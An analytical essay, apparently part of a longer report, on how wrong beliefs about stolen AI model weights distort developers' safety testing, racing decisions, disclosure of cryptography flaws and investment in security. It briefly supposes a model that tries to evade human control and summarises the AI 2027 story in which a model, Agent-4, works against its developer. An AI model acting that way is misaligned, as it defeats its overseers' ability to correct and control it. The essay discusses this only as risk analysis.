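Most safeguards against misuse also depend on outsiders not having the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the company's protections against people using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons. They include filters that check conversations in real time, manual vetting of customers who are exempt from the filters, and a search for ways to bypass them. None of these would stop someone who had stolen the weights, which is why the list also includes controls against theft.

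Anthropic judged the risk from this kind of misuse to be "very low but not negligible" with the protections in place. Theft by a state might not change that estimate much at first, because Anthropic was considering individuals and small groups with limited resources, and a state with its own weapons scientists needs the help less. The danger grows if the state shares the copy or someone steals it again. A developer that believed its weights were secret would keep improving its filters and have no particular reason to press for protections that don't depend on those filters, such as stricter checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

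### The unpublished encryption weaknesses

A developer may also withhold a discovery because it thinks nobody else has it. The encryption weaknesses that AI companies disclosed to the US government in 2026 show why this decision is hard. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were not publishing their methods.

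These unpublished findings affect older cryptography that is in use now. They are separate from the work Anthropic published on 30 November, which concerned two "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the published work weakened some of the mathematics behind those standards, but that Anthropic said it offered no practical way to break them. For the unpublished findings, neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected standards, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. They also haven't said whether the flaws break the standards completely or only weaken some mathematical assumptions.

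Keeping the method secret gives everyone time to replace the vulnerable cryptography if no adversary knows it, but it doesn't protect against a rival state that has already stolen the findings. That state might also have stolen the unreleased model and used it to find the weaknesses again. The companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks of this kind, but a thief with its own copy might be able to bypass them.

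A rival might not need to steal anything. Two companies independently found weaknesses within a short time, which suggests that another team with a similarly capable model could too. The companies seem to accept this. In their statement, which didn't mention theft, they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

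Withholding the details harms defenders whether or not anyone else has them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes security specialists trying to work out from hints which algorithms are affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect both of the main families of encryption used on the web. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the official advice. Soghoian worries that people who don't know what to fix first will rush to replace everything, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems out of service.

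The market reaction was another cost. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. They write that the government and the industry had to work out how to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. If one adversary already had the method, publishing it would not help that adversary, but it could still help criminals and every other state. A theft would therefore weaken the case for secrecy without removing it. It would also make it more urgent to tell defenders which systems to repair, even if the method stayed secret.

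The companies' and agencies' responses make sense under either assumption, because upgrading cryptography quickly protects an organisation against both a thief and someone who makes the same discoveries independently. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography, but they still called for rapid upgrades. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the faster timetable and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

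Others will take longer. Otto gives the federal government's deadline as 2030 and Google's target as 2029. A state that already had a practical attack could use it until then and keep recordings of encrypted traffic to read later. If the flaws are only theoretical, a theft of the findings would do very little harm for now. People outside the companies and the government can't tell which case is closer to the truth, so they don't know how much harm a mistaken belief in secrecy would do.

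### Does the safety work still pay off?

Slowing down after a hidden theft still lowers the risk from the developer's own model, which may be the most dangerous system in the world and will probably run on a far larger scale than the stolen copy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually resemble the evidence-based safety arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use. A developer needs time to write and check this documentation, which is no less useful if a rival has stolen the model.

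A simple calculation supports the point. Suppose an untested model has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and four months of testing would cut this to 1 per cent. If the weights are secret, the tests reduce the risk by three percentage points. If a rival is running a stolen copy without testing it, and the two models could fail independently, the total risk is about 8 per cent without the developer's tests and about 5 per cent with them. The tests still remove about three points. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out any danger that comes from the rival being ahead.)

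The theft does change how much risk remains. The developer can make its own model much safer and still face most of the danger, because the thief's copy has the same flaws. Anthropic's February report distinguishes two kinds of risk. One is the risk that the company's models add to the risk from other developers' models. The other is the risk there would be if the whole industry had models and practices like Anthropic's. A pause reduces the risk the developer adds, but it reduces the wider risk only if others are careful too, and a state that stole the weights to catch up may not be.

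Whether the slowdown was still right depends on how much harm comes from falling behind. In the example, the developer should accept ending up two months behind if that adds less than three percentage points of comparable risk. Being behind could easily add more than that if the rival would use the time to gain a lasting military advantage or to automate its AI research without adequate checks. It probably adds much less if the rival can barely afford to run the copy.

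How much a hidden theft matters also depends on why the developer slows down. A developer that stops a training run because it can't control the model has a good reason to stop, however close its rival is. But a developer that pauses because it wants to be the first to build a safe AI researcher, and use it to help make everyone else's systems safe, needs to be ahead when the pause ends, so a hidden theft can defeat that plan even if every test succeeds.

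The false belief can also stop the developer from using its results well. Suppose the tests reveal that the model tries to evade human control under certain conditions. A thief running the same weights has the same problem and also has an interest in keeping control of its systems. A developer that suspected a theft might publish the warning and the remedy, or ask its government to pass them on, but one that felt sure of its secrecy would have less reason to share them, and the stolen copy might keep running without the fix.

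## The cost of racing against a theft that did not happen

A developer that wrongly presumes a theft has more time than it thinks. It may respond by giving up on security, which is a separate harm, or by speeding up development. If it speeds up, it takes risks it could have avoided and may push its rival to take them too.

### From a presumed theft to a faster race

The developer in the earlier example has a real lead of six months and plans four months of testing. Suppose an unconfirmed tip convinces its managers that a rival has just copied the newest checkpoint and will have it running in two months. They calculate that four months of testing would leave the company two months behind, so they test for one month and go back to training. But the tip is wrong, and the company could have finished its tests and still been two months ahead.

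In the earlier example, four months of testing cut the chance of a disaster from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If each month contributes equally, stopping after one month leaves the chance at 3.25 per cent. But because the company paused for only one month, its lead after four months is five months instead of two, and it could spend the extra three months on testing if it learned in time that there was no theft. By then, though, it would have a newer and more capable model to test, and a rival might also have sped up.

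The rival can see the developer's new data centres, hiring and faster releases, but not the reason for them. It knows it has stolen nothing, so it is unlikely to guess that the developer is reacting to a supposed theft. It may conclude that the developer wants to get too far ahead to be caught, and speed up in turn. The developer would expect a rival with a stolen model to move faster, so it becomes more confident that the theft happened.

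People playing simplified race games behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that the opponent's previous move was the strongest predictor of whether a participant would choose the unsafe option. Participants who were ahead were less likely to choose it. Although the participants weren't running AI companies, the result suggests that a developer that thinks it has lost its lead will take more risks, and that its rival will tend to follow.

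Racing also makes the remaining safety work less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers a developer that doubles its speed. Its researchers have half as long to study each model, or to use it for safety research, before a more capable one replaces it. Many safety tests are also of little use unless the developer is willing to stop when a model fails them. A developer that thinks it must keep racing may carry on despite a failed test.

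Governments can make the same mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of an AI system if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. It adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A false accusation of theft would presumably make cooperation even harder.

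At least one leading developer already makes its restraint depend partly on its competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise in 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

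That argument has some force if the competitors really are close. But a company that accepts it and wrongly believes a rival has its weights will pass up a pause it had time to take.

### Why a leader's caution depends on the gap

A formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why a leader that thinks it has lost its lead would take more risks. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

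A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and avoids disaster, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable both of them are. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and *q* the leader's safety level. To win, the second team must choose a safety level below *q* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under *q* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*q*. It has no reason to challenge the leader as long as

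(1 − *e*)*q* ≥ *q* − Δ, which simplifies to *q* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without inviting a challenge, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. A bigger gap lets it be more careful, and if the gap is zero, it takes no precautions.

The model doesn't include theft, but a rival that stole the leader's model would become more capable, which would shrink Δ. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the true gap is 0.6. The leader should choose a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If it wrongly thinks a theft has cut the gap to 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. If it thinks the gap has vanished, it abandons safety altogether. (Capability has no natural unit here, so these percentages aren't forecasts.)

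The leader gains nothing from the additional risk, because it would have won anyway at a safety level of 0.75. At 0.25, it is so far ahead that the second team couldn't have caught up even by dropping every precaution.

Real developers seldom know exactly how capable a rival is. In another version of the model, each team knows only its own capability, and more capable teams choose to be safer because they are more likely to be ahead. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 would choose a safety level of 0.5. If that team came to believe that its rival had an exact copy of its model, and that the rival knew it too, it would act as if the gap were zero and choose a safety level of 0, making it less safe than if it knew nothing about its rival. Armstrong and colleagues find that accurate information can also increase the danger by revealing that a race is close.

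Δ is the gap between the leader and whoever is second. If another American company is only a month behind, a presumed theft by China can't shrink the gap by more than a month. The developer might still change its behaviour, since it may fear a Chinese victory more than a domestic one, but it had little time to spend anyway. In this model, falsely presuming theft does the most harm to a developer that is well ahead of everyone.

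### When small leads don't decide the race

The highest score always wins in that model, however small the margin. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for it. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is

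1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 1, an advantage of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring state a 55 per cent chance of winning. If *m* is 20, the same advantage gives it a 98 per cent chance. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change who wins. When decisiveness is very low, neither state takes any risk, however close the race is. A presumed theft is therefore most dangerous if the developer also believes that a small lead will settle the outcome. If it thinks a few weeks won't matter, it has much less reason to cut its tests, even if it is sure a rival has its weights.

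Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions sharply when they learn they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

A reliable investigation into a suspected theft could have the same two effects. If it cleared the rival, it would correct the false presumption, and a developer with a real lead could relax. If it confirmed the theft, the developer would learn that its rival was close, which might set off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues didn't model mistaken beliefs of this kind, but they cite earlier work suggesting that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so increase the risk.

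Rivals may also find it harder to go slowly together when they can hide their capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which this happens to two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. A suspected theft makes this worse, because the developer can no longer assume that the rival's public models show what it has.

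Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but both sides may run dangerous tests before anyone wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level also affect the chance of disaster in their model, the overall risk rose, partly because each state gained less from its own caution. A developer that provokes its rival into racing may therefore raise the risk even if it stays ahead throughout.

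A rival that is far behind might not respond. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races, finds that a weak competitor that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If a developer falsely accused such a rival of theft, most of the damage would come from the developer cutting its own tests.

### If the winner can be robbed, why race?

Presuming a theft can make a developer hurry, but it could also make winning the race seem less worthwhile. If a rival can steal the winner's model, the winner won't be the only one with it for long, and coming second is less of a disaster for a state that can soon copy the winner. On this view, poor security discourages racing, and a developer that presumes theft has less reason to hurry than one that trusts its defences.

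By the same argument, better security could encourage racing. A state that can keep its model secret has more to gain by winning, and its rivals have more to lose. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents this as a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. The country's adversaries may keep pace with the project if espionage is possible, and may use military force to stop the project if it isn't.

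In the first model, this amounts to a fall in enmity. The leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, the gap divided by enmity, and a presumed theft may reduce both. If the theft seems to cut the gap to a third, the leader stays as careful as before only if enmity also falls to a third. If the gap seems to vanish, the leader takes no precautions at any level of enmity above zero.

The two effects can be compared more directly through the developer's gain from racing, which is the increase in its chance of finishing first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Suppose racing would raise a clear leader's chance by only 5 percentage points, because it will probably win anyway, but would raise a developer's chance by 30 points in an even race. Suppose also that winning is worth 10 units more than losing if nobody can steal the winner's model.

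| What the developer believes | Increase in its chance of winning | How much better winning is than losing | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a long lead and its weights are secret | 5 points | 10 | 0.5 |
| The rival stole one model but can't steal another | 30 points | 10 | 3 |
| The rival can go on stealing its models | 30 points | 6 | 1.8 |
| Each side can steal the other's models | 30 points | 2 | 0.6 |

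If the added risk of disaster costs the developer the equivalent of 1 unit, it should race in the second and third cases but not in the first or fourth. In an even race, the advantage of winning has to fall below about 3.3 units before the developer prefers to hold back. (The numbers are invented, and different ones would move that threshold.)

The motive to race depends most on whether the developer expects more thefts. It is strongest for a developer that thinks it has lost one checkpoint and then closed the gap in its security, because its lead is short and winning is still worthwhile. A developer that expects to lose every future model as well has less to gain. But if it can't copy the rival's models in return, losing is still as bad for it as before, so racing is still worth 1.8 units in the third case.

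The value of winning also depends on how quickly the rival can use a stolen model. The prospect of theft would hardly lower that value if a state could gain a lasting military advantage in the two months before its rival got a copy running, but theft could destroy most of it if the advantage took years to build.

The table also shows when better security would encourage racing. In an even race where each side can steal from the other, stopping all theft would raise the gain from racing from 0.6 units to 3. For a developer with a long lead, good security discourages racing, because the developer can trust its lead and would gain only 0.5 units by racing. Determining which effect is more common would take empirical evidence, which neither formal model provides. But a developer that presumes theft usually believes its rival already has the stolen model, and only the prospect of future thefts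 would weaken its motive to race. Unless it expects those too, it will probably speed up.

### Whether racing pays at all

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a state should race even if it fears a rival. By racing, they mean developing AI mainly to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, which is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise them in three steps.

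| What happens | Payoff assumed by supporters of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate | After counting the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first set of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then count dangers including AI systems escaping human control, misuse by whoever controls them, and nuclear instability. With the final payoffs, a state does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back too.

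The possibility of theft is one reason to doubt that a state that won the race could dominate its rivals. It would probably need to be far ahead of them, which would be hard if a rival could catch up by stealing its model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.

In every version, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, partly because the resulting disaster could be worse than the rival's victory. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since a state can influence its rival through agreements and deterrence, and its own racing makes the rival more likely to race.

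The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally shows how wrongly presuming theft could change a developer's decision. With the final payoffs, racing is better only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. A developer that put that probability at 50 per cent would hold back, but it would race if a false report of theft raised its estimate to 80 per cent.

Even a real theft wouldn't prove that the rival was racing. A state that could copy every new model might prefer to follow closely and let the developer pay for the research. So a developer that correctly concludes its weights were stolen can still race unnecessarily if it misjudges what the rival will do with them.

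Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules for speed, because AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If he is right, cutting safeguards is a poor response even to a real theft. Someone who expects a short and decisive race could reply that a lead of a few months is enough to win. That reply depends on how decisive an AI race would be, which nobody has measured.

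### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional story about a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's work on better algorithms. An OpenBrain monitoring system detects an unusual data transfer, so the company and the White House learn of the theft immediately.

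The first response is to tighten security and launch cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the attacks do little damage. The US and China both move military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain was already racing before the theft, but the theft adds to the sense of an arms race and gives DeepCent a much better model. By August, DeepCent is two months behind, although a chip shortage limits it to half of OpenBrain's pace.

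In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. They want to stop using it and return to an older model while they investigate. The main argument against this is that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead.

The theft in this story is real, so OpenBrain isn't making this mistake. Suppose instead that the February alarm had been false and DeepCent had remained six months behind. If OpenBrain's managers still believed in the theft, they could make the same argument against a pause, and it would sound just as convincing. They might keep using a model that was working against them because they wrongly feared losing their lead.

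Even in *AI 2027*, a known theft doesn't force OpenBrain to race. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one ending in which the company slows down and another in which it carries on, and they think slowing down is the better choice. The story is informed speculation, so it can't show how often a government or company would choose either course. It adds to the formal models a plausible account of how people might use a short lead to dismiss a specific safety warning.

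### What makes racing needless

Whether a developer raced needlessly depends on what it would have done if it had known that nobody had stolen its weights. The developer in the opening example tested for one month instead of four. If it would otherwise have tested for all four, the false presumption of theft shortened testing by three months. If competition from other American companies would have limited testing to two months anyway, the presumption shortened it by only one.

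Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a well-known regret of this kind. In a 1947 Newsweek article, Albert Einstein said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". But he was imagining that he had known how the German project would end. A developer that learns its weights are secret knows less, because a rival may still catch up through its own research. A fair test therefore corrects only the developer's mistaken belief about the theft and leaves the developer uncertain about everything else.

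Correcting the mistake might not have slowed the developer down, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If a developer keeps cutting its tests after an investigation clears its rival, it probably wasn't racing only because it feared theft.

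## The cost of giving up on protection because theft is presumed

A developer that believes a rival has its weights may decide that guarding them is a waste of money. It may even publish them, so that people in its own country at least have what the rival has. If nobody has stolen the weights, the developer gives up exclusive access that it still had.

### The argument from inevitable theft

People have argued for giving up in different ways, but the full argument goes roughly like this:

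1. Rival states already have the leading models, or can take them whenever they like.
2. Secrecy therefore doesn't keep the weights from those rivals. It only keeps them from people on the developer's own side, such as startups and universities.
3. Secrecy also costs money and slows research.
4. So developers should release their weights, or at least stop paying to protect them.

Concern for startups and universities could be a reason to release the weights, but not to let security lapse, which would still leave everyone who obeys the law without access to the model. Letting security lapse would save the developer money, however, and a developer could drift into it. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, points out that strong security is costly and that every company's safety policy explicitly leaves room to abandon its current plans.

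### Andreessen's nightly downloads

In March 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla argued on X about open-source AI. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would "open source the Manhattan Project", and Andreessen took the comparison literally. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reports that he listed precautions like those around the bomb project, such as security vetting and armed guards, and said OpenAI's security was more like Swiss cheese. He said Chinese spies could simply bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. His "own assumption" was that the American labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading all their research and code every night. He concluded that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized", as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss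 cheese'*.

Andreessen didn't want that to happen. He replied to his own post, "Of course every part of this is absurd", and added that AI is maths rather than nuclear weapons and that governments shouldn't nationalise AI companies. Hetzner reads the original post as an attack on closed development. Andreessen was trying to show that Khosla's comparison leads to a conclusion almost nobody in Silicon Valley would accept.

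It is harder to tell whether Andreessen believed in the nightly downloads. "Every part" would seem to include them, but the objections that Confino reprints concern the bomb comparison and nationalisation, not security. He had also told much the same story in earnest a month earlier, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024). There he said that software companies are "very easily penetrated", and again gave the example of a janitor with a USB stick. He probably thought theft was easy, but he offered no evidence on either occasion that it had happened.

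In that interview he argued that hiding source code is a poor way to protect software, because the flaws are still there for anyone who gets in. It is safer to write code that stays secure when everyone can read it, and then publish it. This works for ordinary software because users' secrets are kept outside the code, in passwords and encryption keys. But a model's weights are what a thief wants. Publishing them may help outsiders find the model's flaws, but it also gives everyone the model's abilities.

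Khosla agreed that the labs needed better security but drew the opposite conclusion to Andreessen. He wanted the government to help protect every leading model, and even to require that protection.

### Zuckerberg and Horowitz

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in a July 2024 letter accompanying the company's new Llama models. According to TIME, he wrote that keeping models closed would fail and would "only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". He argued that China was good at espionage and that most technology companies had security far too weak to stop it from stealing their weights. He said closing all models would probably leave the best ones to a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg admitted adversaries could easily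 steal the technology, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free."

Meta's policy then changed twice. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Over the following year, Meta gave priority to models it could keep proprietary and charge for, as Jewish World Review recounts. *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Meta returned to open models on 10 August 2026, when it released a small one, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

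Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he drops the theft argument and doesn't mention espionage. He argues instead that if everyone has powerful AI, no single company, government or AI system can dominate the rest. He also defends distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

One passage counts against his earlier position. He writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, but that a two-month advantage is still "incredibly valuable", and he supports export controls on chips to slow foreign developers. If a two-month lead is worth that much, it is worth paying to prevent a theft that would erase it.

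Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, has also dismissed secrecy. In a talk at Columbia Business School, he said that even the Manhattan Project couldn't prevent espionage and that clamping down on AI research only slows American innovation. His firm wrote that "keeping secrets was always a delusion" in its description of a podcast episode, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), though the line is often attributed to Horowitz himself. The episode may well be a recording of the Columbia talk, since its notes link to the dean who interviewed him. The firm's stated reason is that Google and OpenAI employ many Chinese nationals, but that isn't evidence that any of them has stolen anything.

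By July 2026 the emphasis had changed here too. In *Ben Horowitz*, another episode of the podcast, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss open models as a matter of security, innovation and competition.

### Money, and reasons that don't depend on theft

All three men had money at stake. Andreessen and Horowitz run a16z, which invests in AI companies and discloses in the notes to the "delusion" episode that it may hold investments in the companies discussed. Meta stood to gain if Llama became the industry's standard, and free models put its competitors under financial pressure. When Zuckerberg wrote his 2024 letter, bills in California and Washington also threatened to limit what Meta could release. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane, a digital rights campaigner who supports open-source AI but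 thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

Their opponents had interests too. Khosla's firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. The Next Web (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell access to closed models, as supporters of tighter controls on the most capable systems. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Elon Musk oppose such controls.

Some reasons for releasing weights would hold even if no one had ever tried to steal them. Microsoft (2026) argues in an August letter that open weights strengthen competition among model developers and cloud providers, and let customers adapt a model without being locked into one supplier. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* notes that supporters believe openness speeds up development and brings in more people to work on security problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open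 Weights* compares having your own model to being a free yeoman instead of a corporate serf, but grants that open weights make it impossible to deny criminals access.

A developer that publishes for these reasons isn't falsely presuming theft, because it would still publish if it learned that its weights were secret. Zuckerberg's 2026 case for publishing would be just as strong if Meta had perfect security. But his 2024 claim that adversaries would get access to closed models anyway wouldn't hold if the weights were secret.

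### What one theft gives away

The first step of the argument conflates the claim that rivals can steal the models with the claim that they already have. The first claim is well supported, since security reviewers rate the leading companies well below what it takes to stop a determined state. But even if every attempt succeeded, a rival would be no more likely to have stolen the weights than to have tried.

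There is also some evidence against the nightly downloads. The distillation campaigns that US agencies described in September targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that received those models' weights every night would have had much less reason to distill them. The evidence is weak, though, because a state could have the weights without sharing them with its own companies.

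If a state kept the stolen weights to itself, the argument's second step would fail. The state would have a copy, but its companies, other governments and criminals wouldn't. A state that wants to avoid the exposure Banerjee describes has to restrict who uses the copy, so secrecy would still keep the model from nearly everyone else.

The value of continued protection depends on what other people can already download. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. On that estimate, if a developer published the best closed model, any criminal with suitable hardware would get its hacking abilities four to seven months sooner. Defenders would get them sooner too, but they would have to repair their systems while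 attackers already had the model.

Secrecy also shuts out the developer's own side less completely than the argument implies. Startups and universities can pay to use most closed models, but they can't download, change or run them without the developer's permission. Zuckerberg's complaint is stronger for models that a developer withholds altogether.

A past theft also doesn't give the thief the developer's next model. Suppose a rival steals the newest checkpoint once, takes two months to get it running, and then improves it at half the developer's pace. A year after the theft, the developer has made twelve months of progress and the rival five, so the developer is seven months ahead. If the rival could steal every new checkpoint as well, it would never be more than about two months behind. Stopping the later thefts therefore adds about five months to the developer's lead.

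That benefit disappears if the rival can improve the copy as fast as the developer improves the original, because the rival then stays two months behind whether or not it steals again. Protecting later checkpoints therefore extends the developer's lead most when the rival is short of chips or researchers.

### Making the presumption true

If a developer publishes its weights because it wrongly thinks a rival has them, the rival can download them the same day. In the earlier example, the probability of theft is 26 per cent for a developer that has detected none. Among 100 such developers, about 26 would have had their weights stolen by rivals. If all 100 published, the other 74 or so would be giving away weights that were still secret.

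Once a developer publishes a model, other states can use it without stealing it. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. The case doesn't show how much the model helped them, and Just Security still argued in favour of open source.

Publication also can't be undone. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them if it later finds proof of a theft, and it will have lost only the benefits of publishing sooner. If it publishes and then learns there was no theft, it can keep its next model closed, but it can't get back the copies of the old one or cut off their users as it could cut off customers.

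Some of the harm from a mistaken release shrinks with time. If freely available models catch up in four to seven months, the released model will by then give a rival little that it couldn't get elsewhere. Other dangers last longer. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear, and nobody can add a missing safeguard to copies that other people control.

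A developer that lets security lapse can later hire new guards and restore its access rules, but it can't recover anything stolen in the meantime. Cutting security also usually means cutting monitoring, so the developer would be less likely to notice a real theft. It would also have poorer records to search if it later wondered whether the presumed theft had happened.

### If no defence can stop a state

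The strongest argument for giving up on protection doesn't depend on any theft having happened. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, uses the half-joking name "security doomers" for people who think companies either can't protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers or would slow their research so much by trying that it isn't worth it. He considers this a reasonable view. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, and states can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

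On this view, security spending mainly protects a developer against the attackers who matter least. A criminal gang can use a stolen model to run scams, but a rival state could use one to overtake the developer or attack its country. If the state will get the weights anyway, the developer might do better to spend the money on safety research.

To see what this reply depends on, suppose for a rough calculation that protection costs 8 units a year, measured in the same units as the harm it prevents.

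| Attacker | Chance of theft in a year with protection | Chance without protection | Harm from a theft | Value of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 90% | 95% | 100 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 10% | 60% | 20 | 10 |

Against the state alone, protection isn't worth its price, just as the doomers say. It is worth paying for because it also keeps everyone else out. The doomers would be right only if a theft by one of the others did less than 6 units of harm, for example because those thieves could already download something nearly as good. (All these figures are invented, and a developer would struggle to estimate any of them.)

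The table also treats theft by the state as a single event, but how often the state can steal matters too. If bribing one cleaner is enough, a state can take every new checkpoint, but if each theft needs a long and expensive operation, even a state that always succeeds may get only one model a year and have to choose which. The reply therefore works only if protection neither limits how often the state can steal nor delays its thefts by much.

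Giving up on protection also makes sense only if better protection is out of reach. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to specify defences at the top of RAND's scale, describes security that it says "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching this level could take five years of research and massive investment. If so, it may come too late for the models that people worry about most. In the table's terms, though, defences that cut the state's chance of success from 90 to 50 per cent would be worth another 40 units a year, so a developer could justify paying far more than it does now.

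Brundage argues that preventing theft is sometimes worth the cost, and that model weights are a good focus for this effort. A developer could follow that advice even after giving up on keeping its research ideas secret.

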